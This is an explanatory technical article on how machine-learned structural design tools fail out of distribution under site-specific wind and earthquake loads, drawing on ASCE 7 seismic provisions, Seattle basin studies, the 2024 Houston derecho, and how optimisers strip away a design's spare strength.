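# Out-of-distribution failure of machine-learned design tools under site-specific environmental loads

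## Environmental loads, learned design tools and unfamiliar data

An environmental load is a force or motion that nature imposes on a structure, such as wind on a tower, waves against a platform, earthquake shaking, snow or flooding. Structural engineers use measurements, statistics, simulations and design codes to size beams, columns and foundations for loads that have yet to occur. Machine learning is now part of this work. A learned design tool is software that uses a model fitted to data to predict loads or structural responses, or to propose designs, and its main attraction is speed.

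A machine-learned design tool is trained on data from particular places, events and structures, but the next building it is used to design will stand somewhere else. The ground there may be softer, or a nearby ridge may speed up the wind. When such differences make the tool's output worse, machine-learning researchers call this an out-of-distribution failure.

### From hazard to design check

Design for environmental loads starts with the hazard, which is the natural event described without reference to any structure, such as a wind speed over open ground or the shaking at a site. The load is what that event imposes on one structure. Wind pressure, for instance, grows with the square of the wind speed and also depends on the building's shape and the buildings around it. The structural response is the displacements, internal forces and stresses that the load produces. Engineers usually compute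 it with finite-element software, which divides the structure into small pieces and solves the equations of mechanics for all of them together.

The last step is the limit-state check. A limit state is a condition beyond which the structure no longer meets a design requirement. Ultimate limit states concern strength and collapse, and serviceability limit states concern problems such as sway and vibration that make a standing building unfit for use. To check strength, the engineer multiplies the loads by factors that are mostly one or greater and the resistance by a factor of one or less, then confirms that the resulting demand does not exceed the resulting capacity. The ratio of demand to capacity is the utilisation. A beam with a utilisation of 0.8 has a fifth of its capacity unused, and a beam above 1 fails the check.

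An error in one step of this chain carries into the later steps and can grow. If the assumed wind speed is 10% too low, the true pressure is about 23% higher than the calculated one. Most designers take the load from a standard. This codified load covers a whole class of structures and locations, so it can miss what is peculiar to one of them. A site-specific load is based on the ground, terrain, surroundings and climate of the actual site.

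### Return period

Codes set the size of many environmental loads by how seldom nature exceeds them. The return period is the average time between exceedances, and its reciprocal is the probability of an exceedance in any one year. A wind speed with a return period of 700 years has a yearly chance of 1/700. The chance of getting through 50 years without exceeding it is (1 − 1/700)^50, or about 0.931, so the chance of at least one exceedance is

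1 − (1 − 1/700)^50 ≈ 6.9%.

The term "700-year wind" misleads people about how soon such a wind can occur and how certain it is to occur. One can occur next winter, and the chance of at least one in 700 years is about 63%. For a 50-year wind, the chance of at least one in 50 years is roughly 64%.

*Where reconfiguration makes a structure stronger* (2026), a study of structures that adjust their own internal stresses, calculates a structure's expected life from the probability q that a load event exceeds what the structure can carry. The structure survives n events with probability (1 − q)^n, and its expected life is 1/q events. Both results assume that the events are independent and that q stays constant. Storms that arrive in clusters are not independent, and a changing climate changes q.

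### Natural period, resonance and the response spectrum

Two buildings on the same street can respond very differently to the same earthquake because each has its own natural period, the time it takes to swing back and forth once after its top is pushed sideways and released. In the simplest model, a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, the period is 2π√(m/k). A mass of a million kilograms with a lateral stiffness of 40 million newtons per metre has a period of about one second. Halving the stiffness raises the period to 1.4 seconds.

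Resonance occurs when a load repeats at or near that period. Each push arrives in step with the motion and adds to it, until damping (friction and other energy losses) removes as much energy per swing as the load supplies. Under a steady rhythmic force, the swing settles at 1/(2ζ) times the deflection the same force would cause if applied slowly, where ζ is the damping ratio. This multiplier is 10 at 5% damping and 25 at 2%.

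Earthquakes are too short and irregular to build up full resonance, but they still excite buildings of some natural periods more than others. A response spectrum shows this variation. To draw one, an engineer applies a ground motion by computer to a series of simple oscillators with the same damping but different natural periods, then plots the peak response of each against its period. The curve gives an estimate of the peak response of a building whose period is known. Two ground motions with the same peak acceleration can have very different spectra, one severe for stiff low buildings and the other for flexible tall ones. A model whose only seismic input is peak acceleration therefore lacks information that a building's response depends on.

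### Fatigue damage and the damage-equivalent load

A spectrum records only the peak, which is not enough to assess structures that fail slowly. An offshore wind turbine bends slightly with every gust and wave, and cracks can grow under stresses far below the strength of the steel. Engineers describe this with the S-N curve, which gives the number of cycles N that a detail survives at a constant stress range S. Its common form is N = k·S^(−m), where k and m are constants for the material and the type of joint.

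Real loading mixes large and small cycles. Miner's sum accounts for this by adding up the fraction of fatigue life used at each range. If the structure goes through n₁ cycles at a range that would break it after N₁, and n₂ at a range that would break it after N₂, the fatigue damage is n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂, with another term for each additional range. The rule predicts failure when the total reaches 1. Ignoring the order in which the cycles arrive is a known simplification of the rule.

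The damage-equivalent load (DEL) summarizes a varying load record as the constant-amplitude load that would cause the same damage over a chosen number of cycles N_eq.

DEL = (Σ nᵢ·Sᵢ^m / N_eq)^(1/m)

Suppose a ten-minute record contains 100 bending cycles with a range of 10 meganewton-metres and 10 cycles with a range of 20, and that m is 3. The sum is 100 × 1,000 plus 10 × 8,000, or 180,000. With N_eq set to 100, the DEL is about 12.2 meganewton-metres. The ten large cycles are about 9% of the cycles but cause 44% of the damage. In *Farm-wide virtual load monitoring for offshore wind structures via Bayesian neural networks*, Hlaing, Morato and colleagues (2022) compute a DEL for every ten minutes of bending measured on three working turbines in a Belgian wind farm.

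The higher the exponent m, the more a learned tool's load errors distort its damage estimates. A model that underestimates every load range by 10% underestimates the damage by 27% when m is 3 and by 41% when m is 5. An error that looks small on a load plot can therefore overstate the predicted life by years.

### Four kinds of learned design tool

Learned tools can enter the chain at any point, and it helps to sort them by what they produce.

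Hazard and load generators produce synthetic ground motions, wind fields or wave records as design inputs. In *Physics-Aware Machine Learning for Seismic and Volcanic Signal Interpretation*, a survey of monitoring methods, Thorossian (2026) gives the example of a generative model that replaces a slow simulation of wave travel. The model approximates a site's impulse response, which is how the local ground reshapes a brief shock. Thorossian confines this use to limited contexts and advises against it beyond the training distribution. This seriously restricts the model's use in design, where the motion of interest is often stronger than any on record.

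A response surrogate is a fast learned model that imitates a slow engineering simulation, taking the load as given and predicting how the structure responds. In *Graph Neural Networks for Fast Structural Analysis to support Interactive Design Decision-Making*, Kuo, D'Acunto and Smith built one for multi-storey frames under static wind. They represented each building as a graph, with joints as nodes and beams and columns as edges, and trained a neural network that passes information along the edges. The training data came from running SAP2000, a commercial finite-element program, on 3,000 computer-generated buildings of 6 to 20 storeys. The surrogate cut the average time per building from 21.25 seconds to 0.072. It is a prototype inside an architectural drawing program, intended for undergraduates. Hlaing and colleagues' model, which estimates fatigue loads from a turbine's routine sensor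 readings, is closer to working use because its data come from operating turbines.

Design generators and optimisers propose the structure itself. *Multi-agent coordination of data-driven and physics-based models for automated design* (2026) combines learned models, finite-element analysis and a search algorithm to design beams of ultra-high-performance concrete. It reports 88% less human effort than manual design and 75% less than conventional optimisation. These percentages don't measure how the beams would perform under loads outside the search.

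The fourth kind is the language-model agent, a large language model that operates engineering software, reads the results and decides what to do next. *Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes PE-Loop, a building-design agent that starts from a written brief, a sketch or photographs. An ordinary search algorithm sizes the columns. If no column size works, the language model picks another kind of change, such as adding a wall or using a different system for resisting sideways force. A conventional physics program then computes a margin for each building code requirement, which is negative if the design fails that requirement. PE-Loop accepts a design only if no margin is negative, and the language model cannot override this check. When a second language model judged the designs instead, 58.43% of those it accepted violated the code.

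Jiang and colleagues also ran every returned design through two checks that the agent never optimised against, one using recorded ground motions and the other using wind histories. With the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 91% of 390 answers satisfied the code requirements checked during the search. Only 61% passed the earthquake check, 70% passed the wind check, and 36% passed everything, including an added rule on beam proportions. The drop from 91% to 61% shows that a design can satisfy the loads used in a search and still fall short under others. It does not estimate how many such buildings would fail, because the two dynamic checks are simplified (elastic behaviour, one direction at a time).

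AI agents can already do some of the work of an optimiser. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts with more than a thousand CAD parameters* (2026), a language model sets about 1,650 geometric values for a stent, the mesh tube that holds an artery open, while other software meshes, solves and scores each candidate design.

Published agents for buildings are mostly demonstrations. De Groot, Hall and Soman (2025), in *Text2Structures*, tried theirs on a simple parking structure, for which it recommended materials, a structural system and floor and beam dimensions. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026) tests agents that write models for several analysis programs on 20 frame problems. *LMBuild* (2026), a benchmark for agents that generate buildable structures, warns that benchmarks capture only a subset of what real deployment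 requires. Older kinds of tool were largely in the same position when Zaker Esteghamati, Bean and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field in *Beyond development*. They found that learned models in structural engineering usually stop at proof of concept and rarely reach real projects.

### Covariate shift and conditional shift

Let x be the inputs a tool receives, such as wind speed, storey count or soil class, and y the outcome it predicts. The training data follow a joint distribution P_train(x,y), and cases at the site follow another, P_site(x,y). Any joint distribution can be written as P(x,y) = P(x)·P(y|x), where P(x) describes how often each input occurs and P(y|x) describes how likely each outcome is given that input. Either factor can differ between the training data and the site.

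Under covariate shift the inputs are distributed differently, P_train(x) ≠ P_site(x), while P(y|x) stays the same. Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022), in *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, use this definition and build a test case from blocks of soft material that contain a stiff pattern. The pattern was 90 or 100 times as stiff as its surroundings in the training data and 75 or 50 times as stiff in the test data. The soft material does nearly all the stretching in both, so the inputs change a lot while the mechanics hardly change. In a structural example, Kuo and colleagues tested their surrogate for building frames on buildings of 21 to 25 storeys, taller than any in the training set. The same program computed the answers under the same wind rules, so only the buildings changed.

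Conditional shift, which Thorossian calls concept drift, is the more dangerous of the two. The same recorded inputs lead to different outcomes, P_train(y|x) ≠ P_site(y|x). For example, the control systems of two turbines in one wind farm might log identical wind speed, rotor speed and power. If one turbine stands in deeper water or on softer soil, it has a different natural period, and the same ten minutes of weather can cause it a different amount of fatigue damage. Hlaing and colleagues point out that control-system data may not capture such differences between turbines, and they added accelerometers, which measure the motion directly. With one accelerometer at the top of the tower, a neural network's average error was 3.1% for side-to-side bending and 5.8% for fore-and-aft bending. Those figures come from a random split of one turbine's data, so they don't measure the network's error on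 other turbines.

It may seem odd that the relation between cause and effect should change at all, when the laws of mechanics are the same everywhere. The answer lies in what the data leave out. Write z for a property that nobody recorded, say soil stiffness. Then

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x,z)·P(z|x), summed over all values of z.

The first term under the sum describes the mechanics and can be identical at both sites. The second describes which soils occur with which readings, which varies by site. Much of the conditional shift in structural work is therefore covariate shift in a variable missing from the dataset, and recording that variable turns the conditional shift into covariate shift.

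The conversion is worth some effort because the remedies differ. Thorossian explains that under covariate shift, an engineer can weight each training case by P_site(x)/P_train(x), so that cases resembling the site count for more. This works only if the training set contains some such cases. Reweighting does not help under conditional shift, because the recorded answers are wrong for the site whatever their weight. The engineer then needs either the missing variable or some measured outcomes from the site. Thorossian adds that several kinds of shift tend to occur together in practice.

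### Rare cases, extrapolation and plain model error

People often use "out-of-distribution" for any case on which a model does badly, which hides the cause. If a site has the same wind climate as the training data, a 700-year gust there is rare but still in-distribution, though the model may predict it badly because it had too few examples. Ordinary weather at a new site can be out-of-distribution. Distribution shift also occurs when conditions that are rare in the training data are more common at the site. Typhoon winds, for example, are scarce in an inland record but regular on an exposed coast. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) calls this kind of shift low-data drift and distinguishes it from unseen data shift, where the training set contains no such values.

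Extrapolation, one of several forms of out-of-distribution prediction, means prediction outside the range of the training inputs, as when a model trained on frames of 20 storeys or fewer is applied to the 25-storey frame. *OoD-Bench* (2021) similarly distinguishes data sets that cover different values from data sets that cover the same values with different densities. A case can also lie within the range of every input and still be unfamiliar. Zaker Esteghamati and colleagues worked with simulations of slotted steel channels that contained just nine combinations of steel thickness and slot length. Under a random split, tree-based models had about a quarter of the error of linear ones. When they withheld whole combinations, the error of the random forest, one of the tree-based methods, rose sharply, even for combinations in the middle of the range, and the linear models performed better.

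The mismatch between a tool's training data and the site where it is used varies in size and in its effect on accuracy, which an engineer can estimate by comparing errors on familiar and unfamiliar cases. The label "out-of-distribution" is therefore useful even if no two sites are alike and every real use of a tool is out-of-distribution. Thorossian comes close to saying that this is so in seismology, writing that mismatch between training and use is the norm there.

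That comparison also shows model error, which is a tool's inaccuracy on cases just like its training data. On new buildings of familiar height, Kuo and colleagues' surrogate had average errors of 10.0% in bending moment and 7.0% in shear force. On taller buildings, these rose to 12.0% and 10.7%. More tall buildings in the training set might remove the increase, but reducing the original 10.0% error in bending would require a better model.

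## What a codified design load leaves out

A design standard has to apply to every site in a country, so it reduces each hazard to a few numbers that any engineer can look up, discarding information about individual sites. A machine-learned tool trained on codified loads lacks this information, and an optimiser seeking the cheapest design that satisfies those loads makes no allowance for it.

The main American standard is ASCE 7, which the American Society of Civil Engineers revises every few years. Its recent editions, ASCE 7-10, 7-16 and 7-22, are numbered by year. States and cities give it legal force, mostly by adopting the International Building Code, which refers to it.

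### From a hazard to a few numbers

For wind, the engineer starts from a mapped speed, the three-second gust 10 metres above open ground. The engineer then assigns the site to an exposure category: B for suburbs and cities, C for open terrain with scattered obstructions, or D for flat, unobstructed water. The category determines the exponent α in a power law that gives the speed at other heights.

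U(z) = U_ref · (z/z_ref)^α

In a power-law wind profile with exponent α = 0.1, the wind at 200 metres is 35% faster than at 10 metres. *Set-up and Characterisation of Atmospheric Boundary Layers in the 10'x5' Wind Tunnel* (2026) notes that a fixed exponent does not account for changing sea states or for transitions between terrains in cities.

Earthquake loads follow the same pattern. Maps give the shaking for a reference type of ground, and a site class adjusts it for the local soil. The class depends mainly on V_S30, the average speed of shear waves in the top 30 metres, which is higher in stiffer ground. The standard also lists the loads that designers must combine, such as the structure's own weight, its occupants, wind, snow and earthquake, and a designer who checks every listed combination has met the requirement.

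This coarseness lets two engineers arrive at the same load for the same plot, and a building official can check it quickly. Pooling many sites also makes the estimates more stable, since very few sites have a wind record long enough to support their own 700-year wind speed. More detailed methods take more work to apply and check. After ASCE 7-16 began requiring extra seismic studies, Washington State's Building Code Council called the method "very complex" and adopted a simpler one by emergency rule (*WSR 22-11-010*, 2022).

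### Three gaps

A codified load can miss a local effect even when the code covers the hazard, because the code's maps and classes group together sites that differ in a property it ignores, such as sediment depth. The codified value is then at best an average, too high for some sites and too low for others. A site-specific study can determine the difference.

A code can also omit a hazard entirely. American seismic provisions covered shaking long before they covered surface fault rupture, in which a fault breaks through the ground. The engineering firm GEI Consultants reports that the first provisions for designing against surface rupture will appear in the 2026 NEHRP provisions, the federally funded recommendations that are the starting point for ASCE 7's seismic chapters. Until a hazard has its own load case, a design can pass every check even if no one has considered that hazard.

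Finally, codes deliberately set the design level below the rarest events a site could experience. ASCE 7 bases earthquake design on the risk-targeted maximum considered earthquake (MCER), a level of shaking chosen so that a building that just meets the code has about a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years. If shaking reaches that level, the target probability of collapse is no more than 10%. Despite its name, the MCER can be exceeded. In Seattle its return period is roughly 2,000 years, so the chance of stronger shaking within 50 years is about 2.5%. Studying the site more closely will improve that estimate but won't eliminate the chance of a stronger event.

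### How two values set the seismic curve

The American design spectrum shows how much information a code can discard. Under ASCE 7-16 an engineer reads two MCER accelerations from maps, one for oscillators with a natural period of 0.2 seconds and one for a period of 1 second. Each is multiplied by a coefficient for the site class and then by two thirds. The results are the design values S_DS (short period) and S_D1 (1 second), and between them they fix nearly the whole curve:

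- S_a = S_DS, a flat plateau, up to the period T_S = S_D1/S_DS
- S_a = S_D1/T from T_S to a mapped long-period limit T_L
- S_a = S_D1·T_L/T² beyond T_L

Suppose S_DS is 1.0 g (where g is the acceleration of gravity) and S_D1 is 0.6 g. The plateau ends at 0.6 seconds, and the design acceleration for a tall building with a period of 3 seconds is 0.6/3, or 0.2 g. That value is extrapolated from the shaking at 1 second, not looked up for 3 seconds.

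The inference assumes a particular spectral shape. The S_D1/T branch keeps acceleration multiplied by period constant, and that product is proportional to the oscillator's peak velocity. John Hooper and Emily Guglielmo, chair and vice-chair of the ASCE 7-22 seismic subcommittee, explain in STRUCTURE magazine that the two values work reasonably well where the velocity peaks at or near 1 second. The curve can be too low where the velocity peaks at a longer period, mainly on softer soils where large earthquakes dominate the hazard.

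Kircher, Rezaeian and Luco, in *Proposed Multi-Period Response Spectra and Ground Motion Requirements*, describe a hypothetical soft site in a highly seismic area. Its design spectrum, computed period by period, peaks at 1.14 g and is still about 0.53 g at 3 seconds. The value at 1 second cannot exceed the peak, so a 1/T curve drawn through it gives at most 0.38 g at 3 seconds, which is at least 28% too low. The old site coefficients raised the curve for soft soil but did not change its shape.

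### The interim fix in ASCE 7-16

Engineers found the problem in 2015, late in the revision cycle. The committee considered replacing the two values with a full set of periods and decided against it, partly for lack of time. ASCE 7-16 instead requires a site-specific hazard analysis, in which a specialist calculates the shaking from the earthquake sources and ground conditions of the actual site. There are two triggers:

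- Site Class E (very soft soil), where the mapped 0.2-second value is at least 1.0 g
- Site Class D (stiff soil) or E, where the mapped 1-second value is at least 0.2 g

Class D sites are common, and requiring a special study for every building on them would have been a heavy burden. The standard therefore has three exceptions, two of which apply to Class E sites. On Class E sites that meet the short-period trigger, the engineer may use the higher short-period coefficient of Class C. For stiff buildings on Class E sites, with periods no longer than T_S, the engineer may use the ordinary static method, because the plateau of the design spectrum already covers them.

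The exception for Class D matters most. It extends the plateau to 1.5·T_S and multiplies the values at longer periods by 1.5, which raises the tall building in the example above from 0.2 g to 0.3 g. Kircher and colleagues calculate that the design force for some mid-period buildings could be up to 70% higher than under ASCE 7-10.

A flat 50% increase suits some sites better than others. Kircher and colleagues compared it with full spectra at two Californian sites. It was enough at Irvine, where smaller earthquakes govern, but still fell short at long periods at San Mateo, where earthquakes of about magnitude 8 govern. In *Comparison of the Seismic Design Procedures of ASCE 7-16*, Heidarzadeh and Teague (2019) ran detailed analyses for several structures in the San Francisco Bay Area. They confirmed the original shortfall and found that the new rules sometimes overestimated the load at periods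 below the soil's natural period and underestimated it at periods above.

Hooper and Guglielmo warn that the wording of the Class D exception left unclear which spectrum to use in a modal analysis, a method that combines a building's different patterns of vibration. An engineer who left out the 1.5 multiplier could under-design a long-period structure by a factor of up to 1.5. A later supplement to the standard corrected this.

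### Twenty-two periods instead of two

ASCE 7-22 replaced the inference with separate values at 22 periods, up to 10 seconds. An engineer enters latitude, longitude and site class into a United States Geological Survey (USGS) web service, which returns the spectrum. The standard has eight site classes for ordinary ground, up from five, and the calculation for each includes the soil's effect on the spectrum's shape, so the standard no longer uses site coefficients.

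Designers may still use the simple three-part curve, but S_D1 is now derived differently. On softer soils, it comes from the largest product of period and acceleration between 1 and 5 seconds. For the hypothetical soft site, S_D1 becomes 1.58 g, and the curve passes through the right value at 3 seconds. Kircher and colleagues describe the change as requiring a site-specific analysis only on Class F ground, which may itself fail in an earthquake. Anyone who does one elsewhere needs a peer review to go below 80% of the USGS values.

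In the central and eastern United States, the new spectra specified less shaking on the softest soils than on firmer Class D soil. S. K. Ghosh Associates, a structural consultancy, reports that this moved many cities into lower seismic design categories, which set how ductile a building's details must be. In Atlanta, a building of ordinary importance on Class E soil dropped two categories, from D to B. An expert group found that the reductions were consistent with the region's ground-motion models (formulas that predict shaking from magnitude, distance and soil), but that extrapolating those models to very soft soils was a problem. The group recommended that the shaking specified for the softest classes be no lower than for Class D. This change is due to take effect through a supplement to ASCE 7-22 and the 2027 International Building Code. The hazard model behind a code can therefore fail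 out of distribution too, and a learned tool trained on its output would reproduce the error.

### The Seattle basin

Specifying a design load at more periods does not correct for ground conditions that the hazard model omits. Site classes describe only the top 30 metres of ground. Seattle sits on a deep basin of sediment, where very stiff material, with a shear-wave speed of 2.5 km/s, lies up to 7 kilometres down. The basin strongly amplifies the slow shaking that moves tall buildings. The 2014 national hazard model behind ASCE 7-16 did not explicitly account for this effect.

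The earthquake that most worries engineers there would come from the Cascadia subduction zone, a fault off the Pacific coast that last produced a great earthquake in 1700. Such earthquakes happen about every 500 years on average. No seismometer has recorded one in the region, so researchers at the USGS and the University of Washington simulated 30 magnitude-9 earthquakes. They varied where the rupture starts, how far inland it extends and where the most violent patches of the fault lie. They computed the slow part of the motion, at periods above 1 second, with a three-dimensional model of the region's geology, and the rest with a statistical method that did not include basin effects.

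*Impacts of M9 Cascadia Subduction Zone Earthquake and Seattle Basin* (Marafi, Makdisi and colleagues, 2020) compares downtown Seattle with a site near La Grande, 73 kilometres to the south. The two are about equally far from the fault and have similar V_S30, so a ground-motion model with no basin term predicts similar shaking at both. In the simulations, Seattle shook much harder at periods above about 0.7 seconds. *Ground Motion Characteristics of Simulated M9 Cascadia Subduction Zone Earthquakes* (Eberhard, Marafi and colleagues, 2020) reports amplification of four to six times at periods of 2 to 5 seconds, compared with sites outside the basin. This is a conditional shift, because similar inputs lead to different shaking when the model leaves out basin depth.

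The effect on buildings was just as large. In *Effects of simulated magnitude 9 earthquake motions on structures* (2018), Marafi, Eberhard and colleagues applied the motions to eight archetypes, standard designs that represent a class of real buildings. All eight had reinforced-concrete walls and were between 4 and 40 storeys tall. Inter-storey drift, the sideways movement of one floor relative to the next, was about six times as large inside the basin as at an equivalent site outside it.

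That figure compares two places. The code already required Seattle's buildings to withstand strong shaking from other sources, including a fault under the city, so they don't face six times the load their designers assumed. The excess over the code is smaller but still serious. At a period of 2 seconds, 20 of the 30 motions simulated for an earthquake that recurs roughly every 500 years were stronger than the MCER, a level meant for a 2,000-year return period. The median was 15% above typical MCER motions.

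The duration and spectral shape of the motions also made them more destructive than one would expect from their peak values alone. The strong shaking lasted about 115 seconds, compared with 13 seconds in a set of records typical of those used in design. The spectral shape was unfavourable because damage softens a building and lengthens its natural period, which in Seattle would move many buildings towards periods that the basin amplifies.

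Marafi, Makdisi and colleagues then used 32 archetype buildings to estimate the probability of collapse in a magnitude-9 earthquake. Designs that barely met ASCE 7-16 averaged 21%, and those that followed Seattle's stricter practice for tall buildings averaged 11%. For ASCE 7-10, the averages were 33% and 19%. All four are above the 10% that the code accepts for the much rarer MCER.

Collapse risk over a building's life also has to include the other earthquakes that threaten the city. *Impacts of Seattle Basin on Performance of RC Core-wall Buildings* (Eberhard, Marafi and colleagues, 2022) found that the basin raised the average 50-year risk for buildings of 4 to 24 storeys from 0.7% to 1.8%, against a target of 1%. For the same range of heights, *Design Strategies to Achieve Target Collapse Risks for RC-Wall Buildings* (Marafi, Makdisi and colleagues, 2020) puts the risk at 2.1% with the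 2018 national hazard model and 2.8% when simulations represent the great Cascadia earthquakes. The estimates vary with the hazard model, but all three that include the basin are well over the target. With the 2018 model, designers could reach 1% by raising the design forces by 25% or by tightening the drift limit from 2.0% to 1.25%. With the simulations, they would have to combine measures.

The most obvious reason to doubt these results is that they rest on simulated earthquakes and simulated buildings. The collapse models in the 2020 design study are two-dimensional and leave out twisting. The simulated ground motions are better supported. Thompson, Wirth and colleagues (2020), in *Basin amplification effects in the Puget Lowland, Washington*, compared simulated waves with recorded ones and found that the geological model reproduced basin-edge effects well in Seattle but less well in the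 neighbouring Tacoma basin. Wirth, Chang and Frankel (2018), in *2018 Report on Incorporating Sedimentary Basin Response*, reported measured amplifications of about 1.5 to 5 at periods of 1 to 10 seconds during a small earthquake near Satsop, west of Seattle. The simulations gave 2 to 3 for the same pair of stations.

A basin factor also depends on what the basin is compared with. Wirth and colleagues report a factor of about 2 relative to ground where the stiff layer is already fairly deep, at 3 kilometres. Someone who multiplied a code spectrum by four or six without checking which reference the spectrum is based on would count part of the effect twice.

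### How hazard models treat basins now

The 2018 national hazard model added basin effects in four regions. Marafi and colleagues' design study lists the change in the acceleration with a 2,475-year return period. At a natural period of 2 seconds, on the same class of soil, the values are:

| Region | Site in a deep basin | 2014 → 2018 model | Site outside or on shallower sediment | 2014 → 2018 model |
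|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puget Sound | Seattle | 0.29 → 0.48 g | La Grande | 0.25 → 0.28 g |
| Los Angeles | Compton | 0.36 → 0.47 g | Los Angeles | 0.41 → 0.44 g |
| San Francisco Bay | Pleasanton | 0.49 → 0.63 g | San Francisco | 0.46 → 0.47 g |
| Salt Lake City area | Salt Lake City | 0.33 → 0.38 g | West Jordan | 0.22 → 0.23 g |

Seattle's value rose by 66%. The rise at 0.2 seconds was 15%, so checking only short-period values would have missed most of the change.

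ASCE 7-22 takes its spectra from this 2018 model. *The 2023 U.S. 50-state National Seismic Hazard Model* (Petersen, Altekruse and colleagues, 2024) covers more western basins, including Portland and California's Central Valley. For Seattle, Rezaeian, Powers and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023 U.S. National Seismic Hazard Model*, adjusted the long-period factors to fit the magnitude-9 simulations. This adjustment and new models of subduction earthquakes lowered the long-period hazard on softer soils in the Puget Lowland compared with 2018, while short-period hazard rose in the deep part of the basin under Seattle. A surrogate trained on one edition's spectra can therefore be out of date when the next edition is published.

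In 2015, without waiting for the national maps, the city began requiring designers to consider the basin for most buildings above 73 metres (240 feet). In 2018 it extended the requirement to every project that uses a site-specific hazard analysis. Wirth and colleagues describe a workshop that recommended multiplying the shaking from Cascadia earthquakes by 1.5 at 1 second and by 2.0 from 2 seconds upwards. An engineer there estimated that designing for simulation-based factors would add $5 million to $6 million to the cost of a regular 400-foot tower, and probably more for an irregular one. Designing for the averaged load had avoided this expense but left buildings at higher risk.

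### A wind below the design speed

On 16 May 2024 a derecho, a long-lived line of severe thunderstorms, crossed Houston and broke about 3,250 windows in 18 downtown towers. *Wind load impact on tall building facades* (2025), a study from Florida International University, compares the storm's gusts with the 67 m/s gust the towers are supposed to withstand. Weather stations around the city recorded 28 to 32 m/s, a commercial wind map put the downtown gusts at about 36 to 40 m/s, and a damage survey suggested up to 45 m/s. AIR Worldwide's *May 16-19 U.S. Derecho Events* (2024) shows a similar spread, with a highest recorded gust of 78 mph (35 m/s) in the metropolitan area and a damage-based estimate near 100 mph (45 m/s) downtown.

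Pressure grows with the square of wind speed, so even 45 m/s should produce only 45% of the design pressure. On these numbers, the derecho did not exceed the design level, so the explanation must lie elsewhere.

A codified design load may not account for the type of wind. Most of a derecho's damage comes from downbursts, in which cold air drops out of a thunderstorm, hits the ground and spreads sideways. Wind speed in a downburst peaks close to the ground and decreases higher up, giving a nose-shaped profile, whereas the code's power law has it increase steadily with height. A downburst also builds up and dies away quickly, while wind engineers usually treat an ordinary storm as having a constant average speed.

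The Florida researchers tested a 1:350 model of a 347-metre tower in a downburst and in ordinary wind. They report pressure coefficients, which are pressures divided by the pressure of the oncoming wind. On the side walls, the strongest average suction had a coefficient of 1.6 near the base in the downburst and 1.2 higher up in the ordinary wind. A façade designer who follows the usual pattern would therefore expect the strongest average suction in a downburst to be higher up than it is. But the brief pressure peaks, which matter a great deal for glass, were mostly smaller in the downburst, except near the base of the side walls and on the lower half of the front.

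The change of profile alone can't account for the damage. A third more suction would raise the load from 45% to about 60% of the design pressure. That figure is rough, since the tests used average speeds and the design value is a gust, but it is still well below the design pressure. The pattern of damage suggests a local effect. At one Chevron tower, the damage was concentrated high up on the side facing a neighbouring tower, where flying debris is a less likely cause. The neighbour, which has the same shape and orientation, lost few windows. The researchers suspect that wind sped up in the gap between the towers. ABC13's *May 2024 derecho* reports that a University of Houston team also found a tunnelling effect that amplified gusts downtown. In the wind tunnel, placing an identical tower one building-width upstream turned the pressure on the front wall into strong suction.

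Hurricane Beryl struck in July 2024 with gusts of 37 to 40 m/s and did far less damage to the same façades than the derecho had. This may be partly because the derecho had already broken the weakest panes. But Hurricane Ike, with gusts up to 41 m/s, also damaged the Chevron tower less in 2008, before the derecho. Both comparisons support the view that thunderstorm winds load a façade differently, but neither separates that effect from wind direction, which changes which gaps between buildings matter. Faulty installation, ageing glass and debris may also have contributed, and nobody has published the design pressures of the individual façades. The Houston damage probably reflects both a local effect and a missing load case, in unknown proportions.

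### What safety factors, special studies and revisions cover

Code writers know that design loads are approximate, and they build in several protections, of which safety factors are the broadest. Load and resistance factors give a structure strength beyond the design load, and ASCE 7 adds multipliers for essential buildings and for those that rely on a few large elements to resist earthquakes. These margins mainly cover events rarer than the design level, but they also absorb modest local effects. The Seattle results partly support them, since about four in five of the buildings that barely met ASCE 7-16 stayed up in a magnitude-9 earthquake that often exceeded the MCER. Against a hazard the code doesn't list, a margin helps only if the new load acts on parts already made strong to resist another load. An optimiser that trims spare strength can also remove the margin from the finished design.

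Triggers for special study cover local effects only if the code records the relevant site property. In ASCE 7-16, they covered many soft sites but not the Seattle basin. Much of the city stands on glacial soils with a V_S30 near 500 m/s, which puts them in Class C, and the triggers apply to Classes D and E. The city's own rule for tall buildings did address the basin, but a 12-storey block designed by the ordinary method was too short for the rule to apply. Triggers also don't cover hazards that nobody has anticipated.

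Hazards missing from a code are added when it is revised after failures. After Hurricane Alicia in 1983, investigators found that gravel blown from roofs had broken much of Houston's glass, and new provisions banned loose roof ballast. The 1994 Northridge earthquake in California did its worst damage to buildings with few elements to resist sideways force. According to a question-and-answer article in STRUCTURE magazine, the code now requires 30% more design force for many such buildings. Revisions also correct how the code treats local effects, as the basin terms show. They can change the accepted level of risk, but some events will always be rarer than that level.

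Code revision is slow, however. *2026 NEHRP Recommended Seismic Provisions*, a session outline from the Earthquake Engineering Research Institute, projects that the 2026 provisions will pass into ASCE 7-28 and then into the 2030 International Building Code. Cities and states adopt that code later, and new editions mostly govern new construction. An engineer designing a tower in the meantime has to find the missing load by other means.

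## How optimisation uses up a design's spare strength

A building can survive a load that its designer never considered because parts of it are stronger than the code required. The designer may have rounded a plate up to the next available thickness, or repeated the ground-floor column on the storeys above. An optimiser searching for the lightest or cheapest design removes most of this accidental strength.

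### The minimum-mass problem

Let d stand for the dimensions an engineer is free to choose, such as diameters and wall thicknesses, m(d) for the mass or cost, and q_code for the codified load. The usual problem is then

minimise m(d) subject to g_i(d, q_code) ≤ 0 for every check i.

For a strength check, g_i is the utilisation minus 1, so a beam with a utilisation of 0.8 has g_i = −0.2. If its capacity is proportional to its cross-sectional area, reducing the area by 20% brings the utilisation to exactly 1. The beam still passes, so a search for the lightest design will make this reduction. Under a load 10% above the code's, the original beam has a utilisation of 0.88 and the reduced beam 1.10.

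The same reasoning applies to every dimension that can shrink independently. In a frame with ten separately sized members, the optimiser shrinks each member until it reaches a limit, such as the member's strength, the sway of the frame or the smallest section on sale. Engineers call a constraint active when the design is exactly at its limit, and an optimum usually has several active constraints.

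The standard conditions for a constrained optimum (the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions) express this as
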